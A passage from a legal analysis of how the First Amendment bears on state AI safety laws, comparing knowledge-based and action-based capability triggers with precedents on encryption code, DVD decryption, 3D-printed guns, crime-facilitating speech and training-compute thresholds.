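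The state can respond by showing that a model gives an attacker help that the published material does not, or by adding an exception for information available elsewhere, as SB 1047 did. Such an exception makes a law look more content-based, but once a court has decided to apply strict scrutiny, the state loses little by adding it and gains a much narrower law.

#### Legitimate researchers

Vaccine developers and public health laboratories need some of the information that an attacker would want. A review delays their work and may also limit their access to that information. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability may train its model to refuse every question about a group of viruses, since this is the cheapest way to reduce its own risk. The clause does not require this, but a court would consider whether the law makes it likely.

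The legislature could reduce the problem by letting developers give verified researchers access before the review is complete. This would add identity checks, which also burden readers, although *Paxton* has made such checks easier to defend. Early access would also help the state in court, because the plaintiff with the most sympathetic claim would have little to complain about.

#### Screening DNA orders and other alternatives

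Strict scrutiny requires the least restrictive means, so a developer challenging a safety rule will look for alternatives that do not affect speech. The most obvious is screening DNA orders. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A law requiring this would stop some attackers when they tried to obtain materials, whatever they had learned from a model, a book or a colleague.

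An alternative defeats a law only if it would serve the state's purpose about as well. DNA screening would not detect someone who obtained a pathogen from a sick animal or a laboratory freezer, and a state cannot easily control companies abroad. A state can therefore argue that it needs to regulate AI models as well as DNA orders. That argument would be weak if the legislature had regulated AI models and done nothing about DNA orders. In *McCullen*, the Court listed several less restrictive measures that Massachusetts could have adopted, and it struck down the state's law even under intermediate scrutiny.

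Other alternatives, such as using a compute trigger, prosecuting attackers, or having the state test models after their release, would serve the state's purpose less well. By the time the state tested an open model, copies of its weights might be on thousands of computers.

The knowledge clause in its sample form would probably be a close case. Its great advantage is that it only requires a developer to look for a danger before releasing the model. Its main defects are that it covers published information and makes no provision for researchers, and a legislature could fix both in a few lines. If a state did so, already required DNA screening, and had good evidence that models help novices, the clause would have a realistic chance of surviving strict scrutiny. If the state replaced the review with a ban on release, it would have to prove much more, including that no safeguard short of withholding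 the model would work.

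## Encryption and DVD-copying code: knowledge versus action

A legislature that wanted to avoid strict scrutiny could base its AI safety rules on what a model does rather than what it tells people. Judges have drawn a similar line for computer programs, which can explain a method to a programmer and also make a machine carry it out. Their decisions give fairly good support to rules triggered by a model's actions. But those decisions also depend on who or what receives the program's output, and an AI model can switch between writing for people and writing for machines.

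### Encryption programs that people could read

Programmers usually write source code in languages such as C, which a trained person can read. A program called a compiler translates source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In the 1990s the federal government required a license to export most encryption software in either form, because foreign militaries and terrorists could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Posting such software on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took steps to prevent foreign users from accessing it.

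As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in C code, and later wrote out the code's steps in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to publish any of the three versions, though it later exempted the paper.

Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, held for a divided Ninth Circuit panel that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. Officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, the president had no deadline for deciding applications referred to him, and no court could review the outcome. Fletcher had first concluded that source code was expression because programmers write it for other people to read, even though a computer will eventually run it.

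Judge Krause's appeals court opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), which reviews these cases, adds that Fletcher relied on evidence of how cryptographers actually used source code, for example to state hypotheses precisely and check one another's work. The judge who dissented from Fletcher's opinion saw encryption code as a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. Mark and Scher read Fletcher's decision as ruling out protection for object code, but the panel expressly left that question open.

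On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the dispute became moot before they did. *Bernstein* therefore does not bind federal judges in California.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said an electronic version might need a license. The trial judge thought the code's function outweighed its expression. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) disagreed, holding for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code, which he compared to a musical score that only musicians can read. In his view, courts should consider what the code does at the later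 step of weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. He sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid because the government had just amended them.

Both professors wanted to share ideas with people who could read their programs. Their cases therefore give developers little help with model weights, which nobody reads, but a model's plain English answer is much easier to compare to Bernstein's written instructions. Martin also required the government to show that the harms it feared were real and that its rules would reduce them. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a state would need similar evidence for either an action trigger or a knowledge trigger.

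### Trading signals and a skeleton key

The programs in two Second Circuit cases were mainly for people who would run them without reading the code. In the earlier case, a company called AVCO sold a trading system, Recurrence, for as much as $4,500. The computerized versions followed the prices of currency futures and told the customer when to buy and sell. AVCO advertised that customers should follow these signals "with no second-guessing", and those who did lost money. A federal regulator sued because AVCO had made false claims and had not registered as a trading advisor. AVCO's owner, Anthony Vartuli, replied that the registration rule violated the First Amendment.

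In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, Judge Sack (2000) held that the trading program Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, was not protected speech. The program communicated in words, but AVCO expected customers to obey its instructions without thinking. For constitutional purposes, Sack saw no difference between a person who phones a broker whenever the word "sell" appears and a chip that sends the order directly.

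Sack limited the ruling because some customers probably used Recurrence only as a source of advice, and for them its output might well have been protected. The trial court therefore had to narrow its order to cover only automatic trading systems. He also warned that instructions from doctors to patients, or from officers to soldiers, do not lose their protection merely because they are instructions. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join this part of the opinion.

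A state's comparison of a novice who follows a model's laboratory advice to a Recurrence customer would be weak. The customer only had to call a broker, while a would-be attacker has to understand the advice, find materials, do skilled work and decide to hurt people. Developers also don't usually market general-purpose models as something to obey without question.

The other case concerned DVDs, which movie studios scrambled so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, took a licensed player's software apart with two people he had met online and wrote DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the discs. He was apparently trying to make a DVD player for Linux, an operating system that had none, but the program also let people copy films. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted an article about DeCSS on his website with the program's source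 code and object code. He said that journalists have to show their evidence. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans trafficking in technology designed mainly to get around such protections.

The Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001) upheld an order against posting the DVD-copying program DeCSS. The court accepted that code can be speech because a programmer can learn from it, just as a recipe is speech even though it calls for an oven. But a person has to understand a recipe and cook it to get a meal, while a computer can run a program after a single click. The court therefore distinguished the program's speech component, which informs a reader, from its functional component, which instructs a machine.

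On this view, the DMCA applied to DeCSS only because of the program's function, so the law was content-neutral. The judges compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that can open jail cells, which would remain neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them. They applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected the argument that the government should instead have punished people who misused the program.

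*Corley* also addressed an objection that applies to AI, namely that calling a program "functional" really describes the harm people may do with it. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had acknowledged this, but he thought closer regulation of DeCSS was justified because every recipient could copy films perfectly and pass the program on. In a brief in a later DVD-copying case, EFF (2003) argued that *Corley* had wrongly created a new class of less protected "functional" speech, and that the risk that others would infringe copyright could not justify banning speech.

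*Corley* is probably the best precedent for an action trigger, because the court upheld a law that defined its target by what a technology can do. The precedent is weaker now because the court treated the government's purpose as the controlling question, and since *Reed* judges have had to look at the law's text first. It also fits AI less closely because DeCSS had one main use, while a general-purpose AI model has thousands, so an AI law could burden much more speech than the ban on DeCSS did.

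### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator, which has no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop offering such files to the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to give digital gun designs to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The law covers code that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group sued, and federal courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years over which should hear the case.

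The Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey on February 12, 2026. Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code but held that it does not cover purely functional code. A challenger must show that the use of code burdened by the law communicates ideas. Courts should consider whether people can read the code, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys. Krause rejected Martin's comparison with a musical score because a score cannot do anything by itself. The capacity to teach is also not enough for coverage, since robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob one but is not protected speech.

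The plaintiffs also relied on the statement in *Sorrell* about information. Krause called it dictum because the Supreme Court hadn't needed it to decide the case. She thought code was more like a navigational chart, which courts have treated as a product even though it contains information. The Tenth Circuit had applied the same statement as a rule in the Wyoming data case, so a developer's chances of winning with it may now depend on which court hears the case.

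The court dismissed the lawsuit without deciding whether the files were speech, because the plaintiffs had not explained which files the law covered, how people used them or what ideas they expressed, and had turned down a chance to add those details. Supporters of New Jersey have overstated this victory. Everytown Law, part of a gun-control organization that backed the state, wrote that the court had confirmed that states may restrict these files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the decision as partly good news for technology companies, because it affirmed that code can be protected.

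The Jersey Vindicator reported that the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something or only code with further signs of expression. According to the docket in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the justices requested a response after New Jersey declined to file one, which suggests some interest. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and the Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

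An AI developer could easily supply the kind of facts that Defense Distributed left out, since millions of people read its model's answers. The decision helps states more on vagueness. The plaintiffs argued that the words "may be used" were too vague because a file that is useful to one programmer may be useless to another. Krause answered that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, even if sometimes hard to answer, and that the file's other uses do not matter. A state could defend the word "can" in an action trigger the same way.

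### Written questions, laboratory trials and simulated networks

Whether a trigger depends on knowledge or action is often clearer from the test than from the statute. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published by Li and colleagues in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover background knowledge that would help an attacker but leave out the most dangerous details. Leading models could already answer most of the biology questions when the benchmark came out, so it no longer helps much in distinguishing between advanced models. More than half of the questions are about cybersecurity. If a regulator used these to apply a rule about hacking, it would be measuring a model's knowledge of attacks rather than its ability to carry one out.

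The Virology Capabilities Test, by Götting and colleagues (2025), comes closer to measuring expert help. It has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored about 44%. The test is still a written exam, so a trigger based on it would be a knowledge trigger.

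A high score does not show that a novice with the model could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to virology. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

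A model could therefore outscore specialists on exams without clearly helping beginners in the lab. A developer could cite the trial to argue that a knowledge trigger based on exam scores covers models that pose no proven danger. The state could reply that the models in the trial are well over a year old and that later ones are much more capable. A new trial would support the state's case better than more exam scores would.

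The usual tests of hacking ability work differently. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a vulnerable computer and retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a larger version in which the model must find its own way through many connected machines. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

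The result of such an exercise is closer than an exam score to the harm the state fears. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the institute said it could not be sure how the model would do against a well-defended target. The sample action trigger refers to "defended networks", so this result alone would not settle whether the model met it. A state that wanted a clearer rule could specify the kind of test network in a regulation and update the regulation as models improve.

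### From an explanation to an attack

*Corley* distinguished recipes from computer programs because a recipe produces no result until a person understands it and acts on it. The same distinction can help sort the AI capabilities that worry regulators.

| Capability | What must happen before there is harm | Closest comparison | Likely type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a method | A person understands the advice and acts on it | A recipe | Knowledge |
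| Writing working exploit code | A person or program runs the code | DeCSS | Disputed |
| Running an attack | Computers carry out the model's commands | An automatic trading system | Action |
| Controlling laboratory equipment | Machines carry out the commands, and people may supply materials | A file that runs a 3D printer | Mostly action |

Exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw in other software, is the hardest capability to classify. Security researchers write it to prove that a flaw is real, and others read it to learn how to fix the flaw. *Bernstein* and *Junger* would support protecting that use. But the same code may also let someone who doesn't understand the flaw break into a computer, and DeCSS was functional in *Corley* because people could use it without understanding it. A legislature could strengthen its position by basing its rule on whether the code works when run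 rather than on whether it teaches the reader anything.

Even then, the law would regulate a model that can write such programs rather than the programs themselves. *Corley* compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, but the model is more like a locksmith who could make one on request. A court might find the skeleton-key comparison less convincing for a model, since locksmiths mostly do lawful work.

The case for treating an attack as action is much stronger. *Corley* read *Vartuli* to mean that communication from a programmer to a computer is never protected, and the commands a model sends to a network are communication with a computer. Even Paradis leaves room for narrow rules about hazardous uses and capabilities.

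A model that operates laboratory robots also sends commands to machines, so the same reasoning applies. But many laboratories still need people to prepare samples and move them between machines. If the model gives a technician instructions for the next step, its output is advice to a person, and a state would have to rely on Sack's comparison between an obedient customer and a chip. That argument would be stronger for a worker who follows on-screen instructions all day than for a scientist who questions each step.

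### Agents act by writing text

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks. When the agent attacks a network, the model writes a command, the software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. The same command could instead appear in a chat window, where a student could read it as an example in a lesson.

The distinction is still useful because Krause's approach lets a court treat the same code as expression in one setting and as function in another. But her approach is easier to apply to a particular use than to a rule about releasing a model. At release, nobody knows which of the model's future outputs will go to people and which to machines. The sample action trigger requires a safety review before release, so it delays both kinds of output.

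People other than the developer may also affect what a model can do. A company might offer only a chat window, and a customer might connect the model to hacking tools. If the weights are public, anyone can do this. A legislature would need to say whether "can break into" covers only what a model can do with the developer's tools or also what it can do with any tools that are easy to obtain. The broader wording would cover more of the dangerous models, but developers would have less control over whether they were subject to the law.

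### The biological advice an action trigger misses

The main objection to relying on action triggers is that they don't cover the help many regulators fear most. A model could teach a novice to grow a dangerous virus without ever controlling a machine, because people would do the work by hand. Neither a trigger for controlling laboratory equipment nor a trigger for hacking would cover the model's advice.

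Defenders of action triggers can reply that the same models often have both abilities. Developers improve general-purpose models in many subjects at once, so a model that can plan a long attack on a network is likely to be good at biology too. A hacking trigger could therefore require safety reviews of most of the models that worry biologists. The legislature could also require every covered developer to review its model for any serious risk to human life, which would cover biological advice without naming it.

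The reply works for the largest general-purpose models, but not for every model. A small model trained mainly on biology papers might give excellent advice about viruses but be useless at hacking. A developer could also remove much of a model's hacking ability, perhaps to avoid the trigger, and leave its knowledge of biology intact.

Using a model's hacking ability as a proxy for its biological risk could also open the law's purpose to challenge under *Sorrell* and *Reed*. If legislators talked almost entirely about instructions for making pathogens and then passed a trigger based on breaking into computer networks, a developer could argue that their real target was information. The state would be much safer if it could show that it wanted to prevent the break-ins themselves and had evidence of the damage they cause. It could then treat any additional review of biological risks as an added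 benefit, but it could not rely on the hacking rule to cover every model with dangerous biological knowledge.

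## The Hit Man murder manual and speech that aids crime

An action trigger misses biological advice that people carry out by hand, so a state that wants to regulate such advice needs a knowledge trigger. The state could try to avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that the First Amendment does not protect instructions for mass murder. Courts hold speakers responsible for helping criminals, even with words alone. But they usually require that the speaker wanted a crime to happen or knew of a particular person's plan, and a capability trigger requires neither.

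### A manual for contract killers

In 1983 the mail-order publisher Paladin Press released *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. Its 130 pages covered how to find clients, what to charge, which weapon to choose and how to dispose of a body. Paladin sold about 13,000 copies. James Perry ordered one from a catalogue in January 1992, along with a guide to making silencers.

On March 3, 1993, Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him. Trevor had a $2 million trust from a settlement over an accident that had paralyzed him, and Lawrence would get the money if both Mildred and Trevor died. According to Reason's *Murderous Prose*, Perry followed many of the book's recommendations, including faking a robbery, but nobody at Paladin knew about the plot.

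The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Hauprich explains in *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* that Paladin was so confident of its free-speech defense that it conceded almost everything else. It agreed that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, and that it had known and intended that they would use it to plan and commit murder for hire. It made these concessions only for its motion to end the case early and kept the right to dispute them later.

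The trial judge ruled for Paladin in 1996, relying on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects advocacy of crime unless the speaker is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. He found nothing in the book that amounted to a command to kill at once, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that Perry committed the murders a year after buying it.

### What Paladin's admission decided

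In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling. Judge Luttig held that *Brandenburg* protects the abstract teaching that violence is right or necessary, but not detailed preparation for it. He drew on *United States v. Barnett* (1982), in which the Ninth Circuit had denied a First Amendment defense to a publisher of drug-making instructions. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in 1998. Paladin settled the next year and stopped selling the book, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

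Luttig based his holding on Paladin's intent. He wrote that the First Amendment was no defense "at least where" the publisher has "the specific purpose of assisting and encouraging" the crime (excerpt posted to a mailing list by McCullagh, 1997). Elsewhere in the opinion, he wrote that the amendment might well bar liability for merely knowing or foreseeing that somebody could misuse information.

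The relatives might have been able to prove intent without the admission. In a second excerpt, posted by Frissell (1997), Luttig reasons that a jury could find that Paladin had in effect sold the book only to murderers and would-be murderers, because the book had hardly any other use and people could in practice buy it only by catalogue. The same reasoning would apply to a company that trained a model on poisons and advertised it to assassins, but not to one that offers a general-purpose model to everyone and trains it to refuse requests for help with murder.

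Publishers and entertainers who had no such purpose have usually won. Hauprich lists failed suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song, violent television programs and an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The mushroom case is the closest to AI because readers relied on the book's factual claims. Two of them ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, but the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check what its author had written.

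### Speech integral to a crime

A state defending a knowledge trigger would probably cite the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct, which comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City wanted wholesalers to agree to stop selling ice to nonunion peddlers. Empire, one of the wholesalers, refused, so the union picketed its premises. Missouri's antitrust law made such an agreement a crime. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the picketing because the picketing's only immediate purpose was to make Empire break that law.

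The Court returned to the subject in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by falsely promising that they could become citizens through adult adoption. A federal jury convicted him under a statute against encouraging or inducing people to stay in the country illegally. Hansen argued that the statute covered a great deal of innocent speech, such as a grandmother urging a relative not to leave. Justice Barrett, writing for seven justices, interpreted "encourages or induces" as old legal language for soliciting a crime or helping someone commit it, both of which require the speaker to intend a particular unlawful act. The Court upheld the statute because that requirement excluded most protected speech.

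In both cases, the unlawful act was separate from the speech. A legislature could not meet this condition by banning a kind of speech and then calling that speech integral to the crime of breaking the ban, because every censorship law would then meet it. *Chiles* also requires separate unlawful conduct. In a series of blog posts, the law professor Eugene Volokh describes how readily people relabel limits on words as limits on conduct, even when the harm comes from the words' content.

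For the sample knowledge clause, the separate crime would be making or using a biological weapon. But the clause applies to a model before its release, when there may be no one planning such a crime.

### Knowing that some users are criminals

A developer may know that, among millions of users, a few will want to hurt people. Recent Supreme Court decisions make it hard to treat that knowledge as aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of one of 39 people killed by an Islamic State gunman at an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money. Justice Thomas held for a unanimous Court that a person who aids and abets must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The companies had let the group use the same tools as everybody else and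 then, at worst, failed to stop it.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gunmakers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Justice Kagan, again writing for a unanimous Court, found that the conduct Mexico described amounted to indifference to crime rather than participation in it. The Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026), holding that an internet provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are copying music illegally.

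None of these three rulings was about the First Amendment, so a legislature can still write a broader rule for companies that ignore danger. But if that rule covered speech, the state could not defend it with Barrett's reasoning in *Hansen*, which upheld the statute because it had the ordinary intent requirement.

Claims about chatbots can fall far short of that requirement, as Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters. In one of its examples, a student asked how to operate a handgun minutes before he opened fire at Florida State University. The complaint accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of reckless and willful conduct and of disregarding the risk to human life. A person can disregard a risk without wanting anyone to die, whereas Paladin had conceded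 that it wanted killers to use its book. In a statement quoted by Newsday, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool and that the company works to detect harmful intent.

Florida's legal claims fit its facts better than the phrase "aided and abetted" does. According to PPC Land (2026), they include deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, none of which requires proof that OpenAI wanted a crime to happen. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September the state also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails. Such an order would resemble a safety statute more than a penalty for a past crime, so the exception for speech that aids crime would do little to support it.

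### The federal law on weapons instructions

Congress has already restricted instructions for making weapons. The statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), dates from 1999 and covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* breaks it into two offenses:

- The intent offense is to teach, demonstrate or distribute information about making or using such a weapon, intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence.
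- The knowledge offense is to give the information to a person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The intent offense can apply to a public website. *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh's 2005 article on information that helps criminals, mentions a site operator who pleaded guilty to that offense in 2002. The knowledge offense applies to someone who explains bomb-making to a friend after hearing the friend's criminal plan, even if the speaker hopes the plan will fail. A chemistry teacher who knows only that some student might someday misuse a lesson commits neither offense.

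The intent offense would almost never apply to a developer. The knowledge offense might apply if a user described a planned attack in a chat, and employees read it but let the model keep answering the user's questions about explosives. If only an automatic filter flagged the chat, prosecutors would have to argue that the company knew what its software had detected. Either way, the knowledge would come from one user's conversation after release. A developer can use a safety test before release to learn what the model can explain, but can't learn from it which users will ask for that information.

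A legislature could copy these requirements into an AI law, and the law would be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. But it would achieve very little, because a duty to review models that the developer intends to be used for terrorism would apply to almost nobody.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

The federal rules on nuclear secrets come closer to a knowledge trigger. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on where the data came from, so the government has argued that it covers ideas a private person works out from public sources. Communicating restricted data is a crime if the speaker intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that this will result. A court can forbid publication in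 advance.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland opposed nuclear secrecy and said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court to block publication, and in *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren did so temporarily. He thought the article could help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war. He did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes the resources of a government.

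The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government gave up. The appeals court dismissed the case, and Morland's article appeared that November.

The order is therefore one trial judge's provisional decision, and no appeals court has reviewed his reasoning. It still helps a state, because Warren blocked speech that he feared for its content, without finding that Morland wanted anyone to build a bomb. He also went much further than the sample clause would, since a safety review does not stop a developer from releasing its model. But Warren had sworn statements from federal officials about one identified article, and he acted under a national defense statute. A state legislature would be predicting the future answers of every covered model. The way the case ended also suggests that a court order is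 of little use once the information is available elsewhere.

### Volokh on information with two uses

These disputes are all difficult because the same information can help both criminals and law-abiding people. Volokh calls such communication crime-facilitating speech. The page for his 2004 talk at Stanford defines it as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that makes it easier or safer for some listeners to commit a crime, a tort, an act of war or suicide, or to get away with one (Stanford CIS (2004)). According to the same page, the Supreme Court had never directly addressed the general question.

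Volokh's examples include textbooks on explosives, realistic thrillers, reports of security flaws in an operating system and a newspaper that names a witness. Most have obvious lawful uses. A report of a security flaw helps hackers, but it also lets customers protect themselves and gives the public grounds to criticize the company responsible. Volokh also warns that a speaker's purpose is hard to prove and that letting courts guess at it is dangerous. If an angry activist and a detached engineer published identical instructions, a jury might convict only the activist.

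He proposes protecting crime-facilitating speech with three exceptions, which a reader quoted from the draft on Schneier on Security (2005). The speech would lose protection if

1. the speaker gives it to one person or a few people, knowing that they are likely to use it for crime;
2. it is of a rare kind that hardly anyone could put to a lawful use; or
3. the harm it could lead to is extreme, comparable to a plague or a nuclear attack, whatever lawful uses it also has.

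The third exception closely fits biological knowledge triggers. It requires neither intent nor a particular crime, and it can apply even when vaccine researchers may want the same information. But it is a scholar's proposal, not settled law. A state asking a court to adopt it would have to show a long tradition of similar regulation, as *Chiles* requires. The state could cite *Progressive* and the Supreme Court's remark in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. Both concern national defense, so they could help Congress more than a state.

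Volokh sets aside the debate over whether restrictions on source code target what the code does, but he notes that a description of the same method in ordinary language is dangerous because it communicates to people. The same is true of a model's laboratory advice, so a state could not avoid his analysis by pointing out that software wrote the advice.

### Rules for crimes that may never happen

The existing rules and the sample knowledge clause differ in what the government has to prove.

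| Rule | Speaker's state of mind | Connection to a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | Wants the crime to succeed | Someone else's particular crime |
| 842(p), intent offense | Wants someone to use the information | A federal crime of violence, which need not take place |
| 842(p), knowledge offense | Knows that the recipient plans to use it | A crime that the recipient intends |
| Restricted data | Intends national harm or has reason to expect it | None |
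| Sample knowledge clause | None | None |

Tests showing that a model can give a novice expert help with a pathogen would not make the developer's later answers unprotected under the current exceptions. A state could argue that the tests supply the missing knowledge, since the developer could hardly deny knowing of the danger, and this would be a good argument in a negligence suit. But the developer would still know only that some unidentified user might misuse the answers, much as the gunmakers knew about traffickers. Even *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups that applied without proof of intent to further their attacks, required the speaker to know that it was dealing with such a group.

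*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is a further obstacle. Congress had banned sexual images that appeared to show children, including computer-generated ones that involved no real child. The government argued that such images might encourage child abusers or help them seduce victims. Justice Kennedy, who later wrote *Sorrell*, held that the government may not ban speech merely because it increases the chance that someone will commit a crime at some indefinite time. The link between the images and later abuse was too indirect because it depended on what a viewer might decide to do.

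A knowledge trigger also depends on what a user might decide to do. Salib argues that effective safety rules must apply well before a dangerous output could cause a catastrophe, and that such rules would be hard to defend under *Brandenburg* if outputs were protected speech. A state would have to wait until an attack was imminent, when a safety review would be too late to be useful.

The state has a fair answer to *Ashcroft*, though. Kennedy was concerned with images that might stimulate a viewer's desires, but a person can abuse a child without such images, whereas few people can make a biological weapon without technical help. If evidence showed that a model gave people who wanted to commit mass murder the ability to do it, the link between speech and harm would be much more direct. Luttig similarly distinguished instruction from advocacy. This answer makes *Ashcroft* less damaging to a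 knowledge trigger, but it does not create a new First Amendment exception.

### A clause limited to unprotected answers

A legislature could try a narrower clause that requires a review only of models that give complete, working instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, of a kind the First Amendment would not protect no matter who gave them. The state could then argue that the rule burdens little protected speech, since developers have no right to distribute those instructions and users have no right to receive them. This would help most against a facial challenge, because few of the rule's applications would be unconstitutional.

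The current exceptions seldom make an answer unprotected no matter who gives it. A virologist may explain to a class a technique that a conspirator may not explain to an accomplice. Without the speaker's purpose and knowledge of the listener, only the second and third of Volokh's exceptions remain to define the forbidden answers.

The second exception would work for a small group of answers. Instructions for turning a pathogen into a weapon have far fewer lawful uses than instructions for growing one. A clause limited to weaponization would not restrict most vaccine research, but it would leave out much of the danger, since a contagious virus can spread without any device to release it. The third exception would cover both kinds of instructions, but the state would first have to persuade a court to recognize it.

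Even a well-drafted clause would delay a model's other answers while the developer carried out the review. In *Ashcroft*, Kennedy rejected the argument that the government may ban lawful speech as a way to ban unlawful speech. A developer would quote that passage, and the state would reply that a review is temporary and bans nothing. The state's position would be stronger if the law let the developer release the model at once with its biological answers blocked, and complete the review before unblocking them. The review would then delay only answers on the subject that made it necessary, and not cooking advice or homework help. This would remove the developer's best complaint about the clause's breadth, though the clause would still not be content-neutral. The option would be much less useful for a model with public weights, because anyone with a copy could try to remove the block.

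## Training-compute thresholds such as 10^26 operations

A legislature that wants a content-neutral rule can base it on the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of the information the model contains. President Biden's October 2023 executive order took this approach, directing the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the largest models. A compute threshold is the easiest kind of trigger to defend under the First Amendment, but it is becoming a less reliable way to identify dangerous models. Several of the obvious fixes would require regulators to consider the information a model contains.

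### How to count training compute

Developers split training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about six operations on every parameter, meaning every number in the model's weights. About two of them go into predicting the next token, and about four into working out how to change the parameter to improve the prediction. The usual estimate is therefore:

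operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For an imaginary model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text, this gives:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

That is just over the order's general threshold of 10^26. With 16 trillion tokens the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under it. The result is the same whether the text consists of recipes or virology papers. (Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate then counts only those.)

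*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of general training, but the European Union's AI Act also counts later work such as fine-tuning (further training on specialized examples). A developer near a threshold could therefore exceed it under one method but not the other.

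No known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. That was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so the threshold targeted models whose abilities nobody had yet seen.

### A lower number for biology

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

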